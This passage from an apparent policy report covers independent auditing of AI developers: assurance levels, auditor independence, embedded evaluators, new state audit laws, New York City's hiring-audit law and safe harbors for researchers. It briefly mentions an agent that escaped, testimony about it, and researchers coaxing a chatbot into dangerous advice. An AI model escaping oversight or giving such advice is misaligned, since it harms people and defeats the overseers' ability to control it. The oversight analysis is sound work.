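The right checker also depends on the claim. An unaffiliated researcher with a paid account can test an advertised accuracy rate and publish the result the same day, but can learn almost nothing about whether a company monitors its own agents.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

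Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can tell how much the auditor took on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides; the conclusions mainly concern a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states, because the auditor sees more non-public information and looks at risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
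| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, but the auditor still can't rule out serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Not the company's honesty, because the auditor can rule out deception that would matter to the conclusions | No |

AAL-1 is the recommended baseline for all frontier AI developers. On the AAL scale, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack would probably rank fairly low despite its unusual depth, because the researchers worked from records that OpenAI had retrieved for them.

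The levels matter in court because a company accused of lying may produce a clean audit in its defence. If the audit was at AAL-1 or AAL-2, the auditor relied partly on the company's honesty, which is now in question, and the prosecutor can point this out.

### When the company pays the auditor

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, which did not reflect the risk. Kalkar and colleagues see the same danger in AI, where the leading companies mostly choose and pay their own evaluators.

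The auditors don't have to be dishonest for this to go wrong. Suppose a company deserves to fail, and a careful auditor misses the problem one time in five. If the company can hire five auditors and publish the result it prefers, the chance that at least one of them passes it is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67,

assuming that their mistakes are independent. The usual legal remedy is to ban payments that depend on the result. That stops a crude bribe, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

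In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. It bars people from taking part in the evaluation of a company if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in it. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, follows AEF-1 and publishes further rules of its own. It states that developers have no authority to redact its results to hide a model's performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio itself withholds information, for example because it would help someone make a weapon, it indicates whether the omission materially affects the conclusions.

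These are good rules, but a rule about shares doesn't cover friendships, past jobs or hopes of a future job. A voluntary standard also can't stop a company from hiring an evaluator who doesn't follow it.

Kalkar and colleagues propose taking the choice of evaluator away from the company. A law would make AI companies pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would assign the work. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the system's version, the methods and the evidence they need. The administrator would compare prices only among bids that were good enough, then pay for each completed stage, whatever the findings. A company could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the skills, but could not pick a replacement.

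Most of this has precedents. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. Listed companies pay for the PCAOB, which inspects their auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, bring the founding members together and provide the first money. This could start sooner than a fund that needs a new law, but a compulsory fund is safer because companies can't threaten to leave it.

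If a single administrator decided which evaluators got work and favoured one school of thought about AI risk, evaluators who disagreed would find it hard to stay in business. An allocation committee with fixed terms and published rules would help. This is the proposal of Kalkar and colleagues, who themselves have a stake in the outcome because they work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation.

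Someone has to check the auditors as well. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would have government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues would have such a body re-examine some audits at random, along with the most consequential ones and any that draw credible complaints.

They also borrow an idea from forensic laboratories, which test their staff on cases with known answers, sometimes without telling them which cases are tests. An overseer could slip a model with a known fault into an auditor's ordinary work and record whether the auditor found it. After enough of these tests, the auditor would have a measured error rate. Judges ask about error rates when they decide whether to admit an expert's method, and hardly any AI evaluator could give one today.

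### Evaluators inside the company

Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026, under pressure from politicians and the public, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like" privileges, including access to models before release. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice.

An embedded evaluator can watch staff make a decision, while an investigator who arrives after an incident has to reconstruct the decision from records. But evaluators who work alongside developers may come to see the risks as the developers do, and the company decides how long the evaluators stay.

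The promises left more unresolved about publication. By 13 October, Reuters was reporting a fight over what the reviews would make public. Two days later, Anthropic said that evaluators would get "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", a phrase that Kalkar and colleagues call vague. It doesn't specify who decides what is enough, and it doesn't cover publication. METR's earlier agreements let companies remove most kinds of non-public information, and the amount they removed varied greatly.

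A public report could give away company secrets, so a complete ban on redaction would be unreasonable. Kalkar and colleagues suggest different versions for different readers. The company and the body that oversees evaluators would get the full version, and so would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. The public would get a fixed-format statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits. When a company withholds evidence, the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient. Without that rule, a company could avoid a bad result by refusing to supply the data.

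An embedded evaluator may be most useful to a prosecutor as a witness. Someone who attended the meeting where staff discussed an escaped agent can testify to what those staff knew that day.

### What the new American laws require

Several states have passed laws on outside audits since the spring of 2026. Some of these laws concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems against set criteria. Only Illinois requires AI developers to undergo an audit.

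Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, a developer that has annual revenue above $500 million and uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

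The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. But the company may forbid the auditor to take notes or copy anything, and may require the review to take place on its premises. These terms resemble those the *Pickett* court found too burdensome for a review of TrueAllele's code. An auditor without notes will also find it hard to defend the conclusions a year later.

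The audit covers the developer's procedures more than its models. The law requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, with thresholds the developer defines. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls. A developer that set a lax threshold and kept to it could therefore pass.

Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the Act limits it to the section on frameworks. The duty to report safety incidents is in another section, so an auditor would look at the company's procedure for identifying incidents but would not have to count them. California and OpenAI disagree about the count.

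Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general. It must describe what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as secrecy allows. Under this law, the attorney general gets only the redacted version, even on request, and would have to use other legal powers to see the rest. The company must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so the report will still exist if the attorney general uses those powers during that time.

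Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, through civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company at the revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2% of its annual revenue for a first violation.

California passed two laws in September, and neither requires AI companies to undergo an audit. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses. The IVO reports to the state each year on its own methods and funding, but the law doesn't require it to hand over its findings.

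If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. An early version of the bill, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given companies much more protection. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Legislators were right to drop that presumption, since nobody yet knows how often such a certificate would be wrong.

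The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI companies' compliance with California law must register. Auditors can't examine their own work, or assign an audit to anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. They must give the audited company a report that describes any gaps in the evidence, and keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the attorney general.

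An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apply the day after signing the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods both for auditors moving to the company and for company staff moving to the auditor.

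Connecticut's HB 5222, which passed in May, creates a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Companies that volunteer and pass can obtain what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

| Law | Must a company undergo an audit? | Who sees the result? | Could a prosecutor use it? |
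|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer, every year from 2028 | The company sees all of it; the attorney general, a state agency and the public see a redacted version | The attorney general can use it in a civil case, but has to demand the full version separately |
| California SB 813 | No | The company; the law does not send findings to the state | Civil courts may weigh it in a lawsuit over harm |
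| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | The company | Yes, with a legal demand, because the auditor must keep the evidence for ten years |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | The company, which can use it in civil cases | It is more likely to help the defence |

An audit can produce evidence against the company that commissioned it. Under AB 1405, the auditor must report the deficiencies the audit identified and sign and date a statement in the report. If one of those deficiencies later injures somebody, the report is good evidence that the company was warned. A company may therefore ask for a narrower audit, so officials should read the description of the scope before the conclusions.

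There is no federal mandate yet. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to have IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department assess them every six months. It had not become law by October and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. Illinois lets a developer follow an equivalent federal law instead of the state's.

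### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced a compulsory audit since July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators look for these documents at 391 employers. The students found audit reports for 18 employers, less than 5%, and notices to applicants for 13. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law.

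Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly. Posting a bad result could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and an employer may see that as a bigger risk than a small fine for posting nothing.

The city's enforcement did little to change this. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department also relied mainly on complaints, but applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so they are unlikely to complain.

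A mandate therefore needs a way to tell who is covered. The city could require every large employer to file a short statement saying either that it has had an audit or why it doesn't need one. Prosecutors could then bring a case over a false statement. Illinois handles this better because it sets numerical thresholds and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027. But one threshold is based on training compute, which the company calculates itself.

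### Cost, capture and the shortage of experts

Even a register of auditors costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the Government Operations Agency's estimate that an earlier version of the law would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If the cost were still $5 million and 50 auditors registered, each would owe $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could pay that, but a university group probably could not, so the fee would drive out some of the most independent evaluators. Charging the companies that need audits would be better, as Illinois does by dividing the cost of running its law among the large developers.

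A second objection is that the industry will control its own oversight. Kalkar and colleagues point to a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. Disasters on that scale are a small part of what officials have to investigate. Workado's detector, Pieces' hospital summaries and Workday's screening software would all have fallen far below that threshold, and Illinois's audit would not have covered them either.

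The shortage of experts is harder to fix. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the staff of the leading companies. Strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink it further, because the people who understand these models best have often worked for a company that makes them and may own its shares. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, Illinois has allowed about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. An audit team can divide the required expertise among its members, for example by combining an engineer who has never held shares in an AI company with an experienced financial auditor and a specialist in the field where people use the product.

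The pace of model releases makes the shortage worse. Kalkar and colleagues cite a count in which leading companies release a new model about every two months, so a yearly test of one model would be out of date for most of the year. Reviews of a company's procedures, like the one in Illinois, stay current longer, but Brundage and colleagues want any finding to expire automatically once the assumptions behind it are no longer true.

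BSA, a trade association for software companies, called California's framework for IVOs "premature" even after legislators had removed a planned state commission and confirmed that no company would have to hire an IVO. The industry has a point that the science is immature. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, but AI auditing has few. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments only "where appropriate", which leaves companies to decide when an assessment is appropriate.

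Auditors can already do some of the work well, so waiting for perfect methods would be a mistake. They can confirm that a company ran the tests it says it ran, or recalculate an accuracy score. Kalkar and colleagues would require those checks first and add harder ones as researchers validate methods for them. Until then, an auditor should be free to say that no reliable method exists.

### Protecting researchers whom nobody invited

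Gao and colleagues did not warn the companies whose Llama services they tested. Surprise checks like this are valuable but risky for researchers. A company may forbid the testing in its terms of use, and it can close the researchers' accounts or threaten to sue them. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where participants called for legal protection for outside evaluators.

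Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbor", a rule that shields people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. It would cover good-faith safety research and auditing, as long as auditors followed established good practice. They want it to be narrow enough that people who cause harm remain liable. For example, it could protect someone who got a chatbot to give dangerous advice and reported it privately to the company, but not someone who sold the method. Companies could still close a researcher's account in retaliation unless the rule also prohibited that.

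A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would instead protect licensed IVOs, making them immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That might attract more firms to a small profession, but a patient injured by a system that an IVO had carelessly approved could not sue the IVO. Auditors already have a reason to please the companies they examine, so they should remain liable for carelessness.
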